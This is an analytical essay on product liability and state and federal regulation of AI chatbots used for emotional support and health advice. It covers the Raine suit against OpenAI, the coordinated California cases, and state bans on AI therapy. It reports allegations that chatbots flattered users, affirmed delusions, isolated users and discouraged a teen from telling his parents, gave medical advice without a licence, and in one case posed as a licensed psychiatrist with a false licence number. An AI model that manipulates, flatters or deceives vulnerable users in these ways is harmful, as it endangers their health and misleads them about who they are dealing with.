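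Drug makers usually address their warnings to the prescribing doctor, under the learned intermediary rule, but a developer would have to warn users directly. Users might not read the warning or act on it.

### Failure to warn, defective design and negligence

The labelling rules apply only to drugs, so people who believe an assistant harmed them have turned to tort law. Their suits combine several legal theories. The details below are based on California law because most of the important cases are there.

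In a failure-to-warn claim, the injured person argues that the product carried a risk that ordinary users would not have recognised and that the company should have told them about. Under strict liability, the injured person does not have to show that the company was careless, but the risk must have been known, or knowable from the science of the time. Negligence depends on whether a reasonably careful company would have given a warning. In both cases, the lack of a warning must have contributed to the injury.

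A product's design can be defective because the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or because its risks outweigh its benefits compared with a feasible alternative. A family might argue, for example, that OpenAI could have trained ChatGPT to flatter people less without making it less useful. A warning generally does not excuse a hazard that the company could easily have removed.

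Negligence also covers conduct before the sale, such as releasing a model after too little testing.

All these theories take foreseeable misuse into account. A chair manufacturer, for example, knows that people stand on chairs to change light bulbs and must account for that. Similarly, a developer cannot defeat a claim merely by pointing out that it offered the assistant for homework. It would have to show that nobody could reasonably have expected people to use the assistant for emotional support, which is hard to do once the company has published statistics on that use.

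Strict liability claims must also show that the software is a product. Courts have typically regarded software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). That may be changing. McGuireWoods' *Can Social Media or AI Be a Defective Product?* (2026) treats the social media and AI suits as converging tests of whether a doctrine developed for cars and machines extends to software. In one of the social media cases, *KGM v. Meta*, a jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube, according to Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. Negligence claims don't depend on whether software is a product, which is one reason plaintiffs usually plead both.

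The comparison with drugs supports a duty to warn much better than a duty to redesign. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the California Supreme Court exempted prescription drugs from strict liability for defective design, partly because it feared that liability would keep useful medicines off the market. The argument that developers must design for emotional support therefore draws more on the law governing ordinary consumer goods.

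### Swayze v. McNeil and the limits of control

Patients who argued that a drug maker should do more than warn have mostly lost. In *Swayze v. McNeil Laboratories* (1987), the plaintiffs claimed that patients across Mississippi commonly received excessive doses of an anaesthetic, and argued that the manufacturer should have enforced its warnings or taken the drug off the market.

A federal appeals court rejected both ideas, in an opinion that Bexis, a defence lawyer who blogs under that name, quotes. The court considered doctors responsible for supervising the drug's use and did not want manufacturers to intervene between doctors and patients. It also thought it "impractical and unrealistic to expect drug manufacturers to police individual operating rooms". It did not see withdrawing the drug as a solution either, because the company could not control how individual doctors practised, even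 if most practised badly.

Later courts have reasoned similarly. In *Kennedy v. Medtronic* (2006), an Illinois court held that a pacemaker manufacturer had no duty to stop an operation its representative was attending. The doctor, unlike the company, knew the patient's history. The court added that a manufacturer that screened doctors might be liable for refusing a device to someone who needed it.

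These decisions are an objection to the claim that a company must also intervene, but they hardly affect the duty to warn. The plaintiffs in *Swayze* wanted the company to enforce its warnings, and a federal court in California later wrote that a manufacturer has no duty, "beyond providing a warning", to dissuade a doctor from using a device on a particular patient.

The usual reply is that a developer has far more control than a drug maker. McNeil could do little about its anaesthetic once a hospital had bought it. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on computers it controls, processes every message and can change how the model behaves from one day to the next. There is also usually no doctor whose judgement it would override. Unlike McNeil, a developer can also act against a single user. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep one man's account suspended until a hearing in May, after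 his former girlfriend alleged that he had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fuelled his delusions about her (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)).

This reply is convincing for changes that apply to everyone. A developer can make its model less sycophantic without examining anyone's conversations. The reply is less convincing for interventions in individual cases, because the developer may be able to suspend an account but not to tell which users are in danger. The Illinois court's worry also applies to assistants, since a user whose assistant refuses to continue a painful conversation may have nobody else to talk to.

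A more recent drug case is closer to the argument about design. A Nevada clinic reused vials meant for single patients, and hundreds of people sued the manufacturers. They argued that the companies knew about the practice and should not have sold the clinic the larger vials, which made reuse more likely. In 2021 the Nevada Supreme Court allowed the claim to proceed, but it decided only that federal law did not block it. Bexis doubts that state law imposes any such duty. Still, the plaintiffs' reasoning would suit a case against a developer that knew how people used its assistant and already had a safer version available.

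### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, according to a case summary by the law firm Tyson & Mendes. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* pleads defective design and failure to warn, each under strict liability and negligence, and a breach of California's unfair competition law.

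The family gives the following account, which no court has tested. Fortune (2025) reports that Adam first asked ChatGPT for help with homework and preparing for a driving test, then began to talk about his mental health, and in December said that he was thinking about suicide. ChatGPT sometimes referred him to crisis services but often did not. He mentioned suicide 213 times, and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's systems classed 377 messages as self-harm content.

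The family also says that OpenAI could have stopped these conversations. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that the company used the necessary technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

As for design, the Raines accuse OpenAI of putting engagement ahead of safety. They allege that ChatGPT built a relationship with Adam while drawing him away from the people who could have supported him (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Their lawyer says that it discouraged him from telling his parents. The lawyer also says that OpenAI twice changed its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, to require ChatGPT to engage in discussions of self-harm (Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*). If that is right, OpenAI deliberately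 chose to have ChatGPT discuss self-harm. The choice was not necessarily a bad one, since refusing to discuss suicide with someone who raises it also has risks.

The allegations involve two kinds of knowledge. OpenAI may have known in general that distressed teenagers confided in ChatGPT, which would support a duty to warn all users and design a safer product. It may also have known that this particular teenager was in danger, which would support a duty to act in his case. The main evidence that it knew about him is the 377 flagged messages, but they show only that software sorted them. A court would have to decide whether a label that no employee read counts as the company's knowledge, or whether the company was careless to generate such labels and do nothing with them.

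OpenAI answered the lawsuit in November 2025. It expressed sympathy for the family but attributed the harm to "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted by LexisNexis. It cited terms of use that forbid people from bypassing its safeguards or using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and it said that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed Adam to seek help, according to TechYes. It also gave the court fuller chat records under seal because it thought the family's extracts needed more context. The same day the press reported its answer, OpenAI published *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), in which it promised to begin with the facts and to make its case respectfully.

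If the full records show that Adam received many referrals and deliberately got around the safeguards, a jury might well see the case differently. The claim that the use was unforeseeable is harder to accept, because a company that forbids people to use its product for self-harm has evidently foreseen that some will try. OpenAI's estimate that over a million users a week discuss suicide with ChatGPT also suggests that the use was foreseeable. But OpenAI published it after Adam's death, and the legal question is what the company knew or should have known while he was using the product.

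### The coordinated California cases

Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, and their plaintiffs asked the California courts to have one judge manage them together with *Raine*. OpenAI supported the request. Matthew Raine and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another suit, opposed it. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request for 12 cases, now Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. He also paused the cases, including any challenge to the legal basis of the complaints, until a judge was in place to handle the whole group.

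Five of the first eight cases concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In the other three, the users survived and allege psychological harm.

The plaintiffs object to much the same features in every case. They say that ChatGPT's memory stored intimate details, that its human mannerisms conveyed empathy, that it mirrored and affirmed users' emotions, and that it kept conversations going. Its constant availability, they say, allowed it to replace human relationships. These features help make an assistant attractive for emotional support, so a court that treated constant availability as a defect would condemn something many users value. The allegation of sycophancy is easier to support, because hardly anyone benefits from a model that endorses a delusion.

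Several of the cases focus on a single model, GPT-4o. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes one in which the parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after OpenAI upgraded it to GPT-4o. The model version matters for design claims because a jury can compare one version of a product with another. If an earlier version was less sycophantic and just as useful, the plaintiffs can cite it as a feasible alternative.

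In four of the suits, the plaintiffs also argue that OpenAI was negligent because it broke California's criminal ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. This claim is ambitious because the ban requires deliberate conduct, and a company can know that people in distress use its product, and even handle them carelessly, without meaning to encourage suicide.

The proceeding had grown to 19 suits by the time the Lanier Law Firm announced that one of its lawyers had been appointed to lead the plaintiffs' side. In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman approved four lead lawyers, a liaison and a six-member steering committee, and warned them to cooperate and avoid duplicating work (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). The approval was administrative, and no court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI is liable in any of the coordinated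 cases.

On 14 October 2026, the day eight states brought suits, private plaintiffs filed four more in San Francisco. Their lawyers expect the new cases to join the same proceeding. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs with other firms, describes three of the cases. The family of Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15, allege that over three months ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. Their lawyers say he had no history of mental illness and that police found no family or emotional cause. The other two plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of conversation led to psychosis, from which they are recovering. Hill had wanted to communicate with a loved one who died, and Works had wanted a reliable source of information. Bernard and Hendrix list a fourth suit, by James Gates.

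These descriptions come from the plaintiffs' lawyers, and OpenAI may dispute them. If they are accurate, the proposed notice might never have reached Habib or Works, because it would appear only when someone sought comfort, and neither seems to have come to ChatGPT for emotional support. A change in the model's tendency to affirm whatever a user says would have applied to all three.

### Causation, free speech and Section 230

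Even if OpenAI failed to warn people or designed ChatGPT badly, the plaintiffs must show that the failure or the design contributed to the harm. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* predicts that the negligence and wrongful death claims will probably be decided on causation and depend heavily on the facts of each case. OpenAI has already referred to "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances". Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the causal link between a defendant's carelessness and a death, although there are exceptions.

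The theories also differ in what a family must show about causation. For failure to warn, the family has to argue that a warning would have changed what the user or the parents did, which may be difficult if the user had already ignored referrals to a crisis line. A defective design claim requires arguing that a safer version of the product would have prevented the harm. Chat records may help here because they preserve exactly what the model wrote and when, a level of detail few other products leave behind.

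Drug labelling rules require a manufacturer to warn once there is reasonable evidence of a causal link. That is a lower standard than a plaintiff must meet in court, where they have to prove that the product contributed to a particular person's injury. OpenAI could therefore win all of these cases on causation and still have good reason to warn its users.

The second defence is free speech. If the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's replies, courts may not be able to impose liability for their content. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida considered this argument in a suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide after using Character.AI. The judge treated the app as a product and declined to treat its output as protected speech at that stage (*In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, 2025). Because the defendants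 had asked for dismissal, the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so the ruling let her main claims continue without establishing that the app caused the death. A California state court does not have to follow the ruling.

A Florida lawsuit against OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University is a different kind of case because it concerns protecting strangers from a user. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow of one victim replies that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A duty to warn users about the product they are using is much better established in law.

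The free speech defence is probably stronger against claims that ChatGPT should not have expressed a particular idea than against claims that are mostly about how the product works. Claims about its memory, or about the lack of any limit on a conversation that has lasted all night, are of the second kind. Claims about sycophancy fall somewhere in between, since it is a trained tendency that shows only in what the model writes.

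OpenAI's third defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that protects online companies from liability for material that other people post. The law covers a social network that carries a user's cruel comment, but it fits ChatGPT less well because OpenAI's own model composes the replies. OpenAI could respond that the model builds on what users type and on text other people wrote. Still, a reply written for one user in one conversation doesn't look much like a third party's post.

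Even social media companies, which the defence suits better, have had trouble using it against complaints about design. In February 2026 a judge in Santa Clara County tentatively rejected it as a ground for dismissing California's suit over TikTok's allegedly addictive features, according to Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026).

In April 2026 OpenAI also failed to halt a federal suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that the company had argued the case was too similar to one in state court. According to the Daily Journal (2026), Judge Richard Seeborg found "substantial doubt" that the state case about the mother's death would resolve all the issues in the federal case about Soelberg's own. Seeborg ruled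 on which courts should hear the claims and did not decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to either death.

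## The view that unproven therapy by chatbot should be restricted

The suits against OpenAI began only after people had died or fallen ill. A third view holds that a product should have to meet the standards for medical devices before it does a therapist's work, just as a person should first have to meet the standards for therapists. Until chatbots meet those standards, supporters of this view argue, governments should stop companies from offering them as therapy, and developers should keep general assistants out of the role.

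The main argument is that people in distress are badly placed to judge the help they get. Someone with depression can't easily tell whether a soothing conversation is treating the illness or just passing the time. In Illinois House Democrats' *Rep. Barbara Hernandez Backs AI Healthcare Reform Bill* (2025), Hernandez, a state legislator who championed the Illinois law on AI therapy, compared therapy chatbots to fake doctors. She argued that if someone pretending to have medical training diagnosed a patient with serious stomach pain, those involved would rightly face serious consequences. Tina Spears, who sponsored a similar law in Rhode Island, said in the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Legislation enacted to provide safety guidelines for AI chatbots* (2026) that many users feel they are talking to a friend or a therapist, but chatbots "do not live up to the professional standards of a trained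 therapist".

Hernandez's comparison suits a chatbot that pretends to be a doctor. An assistant that makes no such claim is more like a well-read friend who gives too much advice, and no state requires a licence to advise a friend. Supporters of restriction can reply that an assistant, unlike a friend, can discuss suicide with a million people a week.

Some of those supporters also have an interest in the outcome. The Nevada chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, which campaigned for the state's law, wrote in *AI regulation in Nevada* of risks to public safety and to the integrity of licensed professionals. Its members would lose work if people turned to chatbots instead. They may still be right about the risks, but their interest is a reason to look at what proof each law requires for a chatbot.

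### The psychologists' advisory

In a November 2025 health advisory, the American Psychological Association, the main professional body for US psychologists, advised people not to use generative AI chatbots or wellness apps as a substitute for care from a qualified mental health professional. Its reason is that even tools built on sound psychological science do not yet have enough research behind them to show that they are safe and effective. The association calls for randomised trials and studies that follow users over time.

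The advisory recommends that developers prevent unhealthy dependence, protect users' data and build safeguards for children, teenagers and other vulnerable people. It recommends that lawmakers set standards for each kind of tool, close gaps in the FDA's oversight and ban chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. It also recommends that clinicians ask patients whether they use chatbots. This seems sensible, since few of the Belgian students in treatment had told their therapists that they did. Finally, it warns against letting enthusiasm for AI distract from repairing the mental health system.

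The association wants to stop chatbots from replacing or impersonating therapists, but it does not ask governments to ban people from confiding in chatbots.

### What Illinois forbids

Several states have gone further, mostly by extending their professional licensing laws. Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect in August 2025 and says that no individual, corporation or other entity may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public in the state, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy as services provided "to diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health.

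The Act also limits how licensed therapists use AI. They may use it for scheduling, billing, record-keeping and similar support, but must get the client's written consent before using it for support work that involves recording or transcribing a session. They may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or mental states, or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it.

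The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate and, after a hearing, impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. Users face no penalty. The Act does not define a violation, so it is unclear whether a company that offers a therapy chatbot to 50,000 people commits one violation or 50,000.

The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and publicly available self-help and educational material that does not claim to be therapy. A chatbot does not qualify for the peer support exception, because the Act defines peer support as help from individuals with "lived experience" of mental illness or addiction.

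It is unclear whether these restrictions apply to ChatGPT. The state could cite the word "improve", because an assistant that talks someone through a panic attack is arguably improving that person's mental health, whatever the developer calls it. But the Act covers services provided *to* improve mental health, which suggests that the provider's purpose matters, and a developer could say that its purpose was to offer a general tool. The developer could also rely on the self-help exception, although a program that responds to its user is unlike most self-help material.

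The Act uses the term "therapeutic communication" to limit what licensed professionals may delegate to AI. The term includes offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress, which describes much of what people want from an assistant, but it covers only interactions in a clinical or professional setting. It does not appear in the Act's ban on offering therapy to the public.

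### Nevada, Rhode Island and the other states

Nevada's law took effect a month before the Illinois one and is easier to apply to a general assistant. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars companies from offering a system "specifically programmed" to provide what would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it. Companies also may not state or imply that their systems can provide such care, or knowingly program them to say so. The titles they may not give a chatbot, or any feature or avatar of one, include "therapist", "counselor" and "psychiatrist".

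Nevada's ban on systems specifically programmed for care probably doesn't cover a general assistant, since its developer programmed it for nearly every use. The rule on claims covers it, but only if the company makes the claim or knowingly causes the assistant to make it. If a user asks ChatGPT to act as a therapist and it does, Nevada would have to show that OpenAI knowingly caused this. A careful developer that hires clinicians to train its model to respond better to distress also gives the state slightly more reason to call the model specifically programmed for care.

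Rhode Island copied the Illinois ban almost word for word, with several changes. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) defines therapy as services "to diagnose or treat", dropping "improve" from the Illinois wording, so a developer can more easily argue that ordinary comfort falls outside the definition. The Act exempts AI tools that the FDA has cleared and research that a health facility's ethics board has approved. It also lets therapists discuss a client's own use of AI and, within an established relationship and with consent, use AI in therapeutic communication.

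| | Illinois | Nevada | Rhode Island |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | August 2025 | July 2025 | June 2026 |
| What companies may not do | Provide, advertise or offer therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it | Offer a system specifically programmed for professional care, or imply that a system can provide it | Provide, advertise or offer therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it |
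| Care covered | Services to diagnose, treat or improve mental health | Diagnosis, treatment or prevention of mental illness and emotional or behavioural disorders | Services to diagnose or treat mental health |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 per violation | $15,000 per violation | None stated for this ban |
| Exempts products the FDA has cleared | No | No | Yes |

The last row matters most for the view that *unproven* therapy should be restricted. In Rhode Island, a company can earn an exemption by proving its product to the FDA. In Illinois, even a chatbot with excellent trial results could not offer therapy to the public on its own, because the law restricts who can conduct therapy, regardless of whether it works. Illinois has adopted the stronger principle that therapy should come from people, so Therabot's randomised trial would make no difference there.

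Rhode Island's ban may be hard to enforce. Its text sets penalties only for breaches of confidentiality, although a state health agency may investigate other violations and write further rules. The law took effect on 22 June 2026, according to Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026).

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists seven states with such laws as of November 2026. The other four are Colorado, Maine, Tennessee and Vermont, and their laws differ more than the title suggests. *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that Vermont prohibits AI systems that deliver mental health services independently, and that Maine treats AI therapy without a licensed professional as an unfair trade practice. Tennessee forbids only systems that advertise or represent themselves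 as qualified mental health professionals, so a general assistant that always denied being a therapist could do any amount of counselling and still comply.

### Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI

Pennsylvania has no such statute. On 1 May 2026 its Department of State instead sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, under the Medical Practice Act. The Act, which has been in force for decades according to Duane Morris' *No AI Law, No Problem*, forbids anyone but a licensed doctor to practise medicine, purport to practise it or use a doctor's title.

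The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator opened a free account and searched for "psychiatry". One of the many characters that came up was "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." The investigator told Emilie that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The character mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It then claimed to have studied at Imperial College London and to hold a Pennsylvania licence, and gave an invalid licence number. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

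The state wants a court order to stop the conduct, not damages, and under the Act it need not show that anyone was injured. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI* calls the suit the first of its kind announced by a governor. The court will have to decide whether a company practises medicine when a character on its platform claims to be a doctor, even though a user may have created that character. The National Law Review suggests that disclaimers may not be enough to protect such platforms if the court accepts the state's theory.

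Emilie was not unusual. After the state sued, a reporter for the news organisation Spotlight PA chose or created doctor characters on ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. White (2026) reports in *Multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* that characters on five of them, Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI, gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when prompted. Because the reporter prompted the characters, the test doesn't show how often they make such claims to people who aren't trying to elicit them.

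Pennsylvania's case depends almost entirely on the false title and licence number. If a general assistant had discussed the investigator's low mood, mentioned depression and advised him to see a doctor, it would have done much of what Emilie did, but the state could not have used this argument against it. The Act's ban on practising medicine does not depend on a title, so Pennsylvania could in principle bring a different case against such an assistant, but it would have to show that the conversation itself was medical practice.

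### The California suits over unlicensed medical advice

Several plaintiffs in California are making that argument against OpenAI. David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington State, has the case closest to emotional support. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, he alleges that ChatGPT advised him on treating his mental health problems, helped him choose medications and instructed him on doses. He also says it reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor, and that he was hospitalized with mental health problems soon after he began consulting it.

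Scott Winters, a former pastor, sued in July 2026 over a physical illness. His case illustrates how an ordinary assistant can gradually take on a clinical role. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), he began in June 2024 by asking about geography, politics and the Bible, and asked about his medical conditions only in general terms. When he asked that October why his thigh went numb, ChatGPT told him to consult a healthcare provider. By February 2025, it was interpreting a test result, asking for more personal details and offering to help with a treatment plan. The complaint alleges that the disclaimers became rarer as the conversations got longer.

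Winters says that ChatGPT then diagnosed a nervous system disorder, drew on his religious faith to reassure him and advised him to rest in a recliner. In July 2025 he nearly died from blood clots in his lungs, which his doctors thought his immobility had probably caused. He also says his attachment to ChatGPT isolated him from relatives who wanted him to seek care. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that ChatGPT is not designed to replace a health professional, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man* (2026).

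His eight claims include the unauthorised practice of medicine and the violation of a recent California law on AI in health care, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*. That law is probably Assembly Bill 489, which since January 2026 has barred AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed professional. The older ban on unlicensed practice may help Winters's case more, because California's statute covers anyone who diagnoses or treats a "physical or mental condition" without a licence, whether or not they use a professional title.

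Other families have made similar allegations, in complaints that accuse ChatGPT of the unlicensed practice of medicine. One complaint concerns a student's death from an overdose (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*). Another is from the parents of a woman with epilepsy who, they say, followed ChatGPT's plan for reducing her medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

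If these claims succeed, a general assistant could break licensing law by acting like a doctor, even if it never calls itself one. But the claims all involve a diagnosis, a medicine or a treatment plan. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a lonely weekend and gets a sympathetic reply has received neither a diagnosis nor a treatment in the usual sense, so licensing law would not cover most emotional support even if the plaintiffs won every claim.

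### Are health chatbots already medical devices?

Medical device law could also be used to restrict these chatbots. A product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease, and the FDA judges that intent from the product's design and circumstances as well as the maker's claims. Two student writers, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, rely on this broad definition in *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, published by the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard.

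Martin and Peile's argument concerns ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 to help people understand test results and prepare for appointments, using medical records they upload. OpenAI describes it as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Martin and Peile respond that people will inevitably ask it about a lingering cough or a worrying mark on the skin, and that OpenAI knows users already ask the ordinary ChatGPT health questions. They argue that if OpenAI has not built in safeguards against such use, it has chosen a design that permits diagnosis, and that the design is evidence of its intent. Since the FDA can regulate a product because of a single medical function, the harmless functions would not exempt the rest.

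The argument is plausible for a product that has "Health" in its name and reads medical records. Its weak step is inferring that developers intend any use they fail to prevent. By that reasoning, a search engine would also be a medical device, because people look up their symptoms on it and nothing stops them. The argument is weaker still for the ordinary ChatGPT, and weakest for comfort and companionship, which need not involve a disease.

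Martin and Peile also think the FDA should be obliged to act, but the courts are unlikely to force it to. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), which also concerned an unapproved use of approved drugs, the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Winters has meanwhile asked a court directly to block Health in ChatGPT, a feature OpenAI launched the day after he sued, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026).

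### The wellness exemption

The FDA often does not regulate software related to mental health. Federal law excludes software from the definition of a medical device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to any disease. The FDA also chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products that meet the definition. One example in the FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) is an app that offers people with psychiatric diagnoses a "skill of the day" to use when their anxiety rises.

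The agency reissued its guidance on general wellness products in January 2026. A product qualifies if its maker promotes it only for general wellness and it poses little risk to users. Relaxation, stress management and better sleep count as wellness, but treating an anxiety disorder does not. The revisions did not change this distinction. They mainly concerned wearables that estimate measurements such as blood pressure.

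A company can therefore offer a conversation as help with stress without FDA review, but needs review to offer the same conversation as treatment for an anxiety disorder. The FDA acknowledges that users may not know the difference between a wellness app and a medical device. The low-risk requirement might be harder for chatbots to meet than the requirement about claims. A music app that plays soothing sounds is clearly low-risk, but a developer facing dozens of lawsuits over deaths and psychosis would have more trouble arguing that open-ended conversation with people in distress is low-risk.

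### A hypothetical therapy device for depression

In November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, how it should evaluate a therapist built on a large language model. By then the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices and fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, but no device that was both.

The committee considered a hypothetical patient and product. A doctor had diagnosed the patient with major depression. The patient was tearful under growing stress and had refused therapy, but was willing to try software. The product was prescription-only, for adults aged 22 or over who were not in therapy, and the patient would use it alone at home.

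According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee saw benefits, above all earlier access to therapy for people in rural and poorly served areas. But it worried that the model would invent things or miss cues a human therapist would notice. It wanted a clinician to examine the patient before prescribing the device, partly because drug use or a metabolic illness can cause psychiatric symptoms. It also wanted the clinician to agree on a plan in case the patient got worse, and it discussed a one-tap button for reaching emergency help.

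Committee members wanted trials with participants who resemble real patients, and analyses that count harms and missed warning signs. They doubted that a waiting list was an adequate comparison. People who receive attention from a new device tend to improve more than people who receive nothing, whether or not the therapy itself works, so the FDA's paper favours comparison with a sham version that lacks only the therapeutic part. The committee also thought the label should make clear that the product is not a human therapist, warn against overuse, and state who may prescribe it and how its maker tested it.

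The FDA then changed the scenario in three steps. First, the company sold the device without a prescription to people with a diagnosis. Next, the device diagnosed and treated depression by itself. Finally, it handled several conditions related to sadness, for people who felt sad but had no diagnosis and had never seen a clinician. These users resemble the typical person who confides in ChatGPT much more than the patient with a prescription does.

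The committee was more comfortable with devices for mild symptoms than with devices for moderate or severe depression. For devices that work alone, it wanted good, long trials run by independent investigators, and suggested that these devices might have to do as well as ones with human involvement. The risks it listed included self-harm and unhealthy one-sided attachments to the chatbot. For people aged 21 and under, it wanted products designed for each age group, limits on screen time and a clear separation between wellness and medical care.

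The discussion did not set policy, and the FDA's paper states that this was not its purpose. But it suggests how much proof experts would expect from a company that wanted to sell AI therapy openly. The same people may be having similar conversations with a general assistant, which has none of these protections. A therapy company that seeks approval therefore has to spend years on trials while competing with a free product that doesn't have to go through them.

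### The first clearance of a patient-facing language model

The FDA has since cleared one product in which patients talk to a language model, though not for mental health. UpDoc's diabetes app guides patients through changes to their insulin under a plan their doctor has set. The agency cleared the app in December 2025, and the company announced it in June 2026. UpDoc calls it the first FDA-cleared medical software with a patient-facing language model. The law firm Steptoe explains that a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, while the language model only handles the conversation. The FDA put the app in the same category as drug dose calculators.

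This separation makes the app much easier to test, because the same inputs always produce the same dose. The design would be hard to copy for therapy, where the conversation is the treatment and a separate algorithm has no dose to calculate. A therapy company could have the model choose from replies that clinicians had approved, as older scripted chatbots did, but the product would lose much of what attracts people to ChatGPT. Steptoe expects later applicants to let the model make a little more of the decision with each new product.

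### Drugs that patients can get only under conditions

Regulators can restrict a treatment without banning it. Since 2007, Congress has let the FDA require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for a drug with serious risks. Many of these programmes do little more than provide extra information. The strictest are for drugs that work but are too dangerous to approve without further safeguards. They can require special certification for doctors and pharmacies, laboratory tests before each supply is dispensed, or monitoring while the patient takes the drug.

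The programme for isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects, requires patients who could become pregnant to have a negative pregnancy test before a pharmacy may supply it. When the FDA approved esketamine, a nasal spray for depression that other drugs have failed to relieve, it required patients to use the spray in a certified clinic and stay under observation for at least two hours.

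Such programmes usually control how patients get a drug rather than what doctors prescribe it for. When Alfred Caronia was promoting Xyrem, the FDA allowed only one pharmacy in the country to distribute it, but doctors could still prescribe it off-label. A similar rule for assistants would let people keep seeking emotional support under conditions such as proof of age, a limit on the length of late-night conversations or, for anything resembling treatment, a clinician who follows the user's progress. Rhode Island's provision for AI within an existing therapeutic relationship already works somewhat like this.

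The conditions on a drug depend on people who can withhold it. A pharmacist can refuse to hand over isotretinoin until the pregnancy test result arrives. With a general assistant, only the developer can refuse, and it must first recognise that a conversation about a bad week at work has become counselling. The strictest programmes also apply to drugs already shown to be effective, and nobody has shown that general assistants are an effective treatment for anything.

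By law, these conditions must not place an undue burden on patients' access, particularly for people who already struggle to get care. The FDA has removed them when it concluded they were no longer needed. Clozapine, an antipsychotic for schizophrenia that resists other drugs, can dangerously lower white blood cell counts, and for years patients could get it only if their doctors reported regular blood tests. In 2025 the agency ended that requirement, partly to make the drug easier to get, but it kept the warning on the label and still recommends the tests.

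## The view that access should stay open while developers reduce the harm

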